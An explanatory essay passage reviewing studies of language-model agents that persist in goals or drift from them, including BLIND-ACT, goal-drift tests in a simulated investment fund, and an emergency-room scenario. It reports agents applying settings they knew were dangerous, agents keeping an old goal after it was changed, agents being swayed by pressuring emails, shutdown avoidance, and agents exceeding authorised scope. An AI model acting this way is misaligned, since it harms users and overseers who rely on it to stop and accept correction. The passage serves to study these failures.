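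The impossible tasks are like case (b), in which a fanatical agent would give up. One agent, Claude Sonnet 4, noted that the disk had only 54 GB and that the request was unrealistic, but tried anyway because the user had asked for it. In this respect it was more persistent than Cohen and Levesque's fanatic.

Claude Opus 4 showed blind intentions in 63.3% of tasks and DeepSeek-R1 in 95.5%. The two smallest models had as many harmful intentions as the others but carried out fewer of them, so they seem to have been safer only because they were less competent. This fits the argument that a persistent agent becomes more dangerous as it becomes more capable.

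Shayegani and colleagues also added instructions to consider safety and feasibility, or to pause and reflect before every step. With the instruction to reflect, the rate fell from 84.4% to 44.4% for GPT-4.1 and from 63.3% to 21.1% for Claude Opus 4. Most other models improved less. Some agents recognised a danger and went ahead anyway. For example, o4-mini explained that a setting would let anyone read and change the user's files, recommended a safer one, and then applied the dangerous setting.

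Shayegani and colleagues refined the tasks through pilot runs until they reliably produced the behaviour, so the 80.8% figure does not show that agents behave this way in most ordinary tasks. The models tested are from 2025 or earlier, and the rates for current models may be quite different. Still, the experiment shows that several capable models could miss or override fairly obvious reasons to stop.

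### Can other people change a language model's goal?

The *Technical Report* on goal drift by Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025) studied the opposite failure, in which an agent moves away from the goal it was given. Four language models each managed a simulated investment fund. The system prompt, which contains the developer's standing instructions, set each agent's goal as either maximising profits or minimising carbon emissions. The agent then received news articles and emails that pushed it towards the other goal without directly ordering it to change.

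The drift score is roughly the drop in the share of the budget that the agent invests in line with its goal. If that share is 80% without pressure and 60% under pressure, the score is 0.2. When the goal was profit and the system prompt simply stated it, the scores ranged from 0.51 to 0.93. When the goal was to cut emissions, they ranged from 0.25 to 0.37. A firmer instruction to pursue only the stated goal significantly reduced drift in every model. The emails were most effective at swaying the agents when they appealed to helpfulness, harmlessness or honesty. These agents resemble the hospital robot that lets a visitor talk it out of a delivery.

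Another part of the experiment tested whether agents could drop a temporary goal. The system prompt told them to pursue profits until the fund reached a certain size, and then to return to cutting emissions and sell their high-emission stocks. GPT-4o mini drifted substantially after only 16 steps of pursuing profits. Claude 3.5 Sonnet went back to buying the right stocks in all 240 of its runs, even after 64 steps. Across the models, agents were worse at selling the high-emission stocks than at buying the right new ones.

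In *Inherited Goal Drift*, Menon, Saebo and colleagues (2026) repeated the experiment with newer models, including GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. Under pressure alone, the newer models barely drifted over 30 steps. But when they took over from an older model that had already drifted, several continued in the same direction. Only GPT-5.1 consistently resisted drift across the tests.

Menon and colleagues warn that agents that resist drift may also be less corrigible. They tested this more directly by having each model pursue profits for 15 steps, then changing the goal in the system prompt to cutting emissions. The GPT and Gemini models switched immediately. Qwen3-235B and the standard version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 consistently kept to the old goal, but the Claude Sonnet 4.5 version that reasons at length before acting usually switched.

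This may not show an agent refusing to revise its goal, because Menon and colleagues changed the original prompt without sending the agent any message about it, and the models may not have noticed. A nurse who replaced the delivery list in the robot's drawer without telling it would likewise learn little about whether the robot obeys cancellations.

In another of their tests, the system prompt told the agent to maximise profits, and a user's message immediately afterwards told it to cut emissions. GPT-5.1 and GPT-5-mini followed the system prompt in every run, whereas the Gemini models and the standard Claude Sonnet 4.5 rarely did. The right response depends on whether the user has the authority to change the goal. An agent that follows the latest message is easy to correct, but anyone who can send it a message can change its goal.

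A low drift score is not always good either. In Menon and colleagues' simulated emergency room, the system prompt tells the agent to prioritize insured patients, but it also receives messages urging it to treat the sickest first. Critical patients have a 20% chance of dying at each step. An agent that keeps insured patients at the front of the queue gets a perfect score even if others die, because the score measures obedience to the original goal, not whether that goal is worth keeping.

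### What explains the persistence?

An agent can keep pursuing a goal without having a stored intention that resists revision. Whether it has a persistent goal in Cohen and Levesque's sense depends on what it would do if it learned that its reasons for the goal no longer held, and a single run in which it finishes a task cannot show this. Arike and colleagues explicitly make no claims about what happens inside their agents.

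The behavior may instead come from training. If developers reward a model for completing tasks, and nearly all the training tasks are worth completing, the model has little opportunity to learn when to stop. It would then carry on out of something like habit rather than commitment to any particular goal. This explanation would fit the agents that described a danger and went ahead, though Shayegani and colleagues did not test it.

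A model may also continue whatever pattern it finds in its own record. Arike and colleagues replaced the agent's earlier messages with meaningless strings and found that more strings led to more drift. A single message of the same length that repeated one symbol caused much less drift in nearly every case. This suggests that the examples in the record mattered more than the distance from the original instructions. Arike and colleagues consider the evidence only suggestive, because most of the correlations were not statistically significant. The newer models' tendency to inherit drift from a weaker agent is also consistent with this explanation.

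Unclear instructions explain some cases, and an agent that stops the behaviour once it understands the request is not fanatical. Menon and colleagues found that GPT-5-mini kept to its goal much better when the prompt stated that the agent should also reinvest money tied up in existing stocks. Thorstad reviews tests in which some models avoided being shut down and reports that clearer instructions reduced or eliminated this behaviour.

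In 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic both disclosed incidents in which their agents exceeded their authorised scope, but an agent can do this because it misunderstands its limits or because it refuses to give up a goal.

In the BLIND-ACT experiment, Claude Opus 4 showed blind intentions only a third as often when the system prompt asked it to reflect, which is also evidence against a fixed intention in at least some models. But that instruction was there from the start. To test whether an agent resists revision, a researcher would have to let it begin a task, have an authorised person clearly withdraw the task and explain why, and then see whether the agent still tried to complete it.
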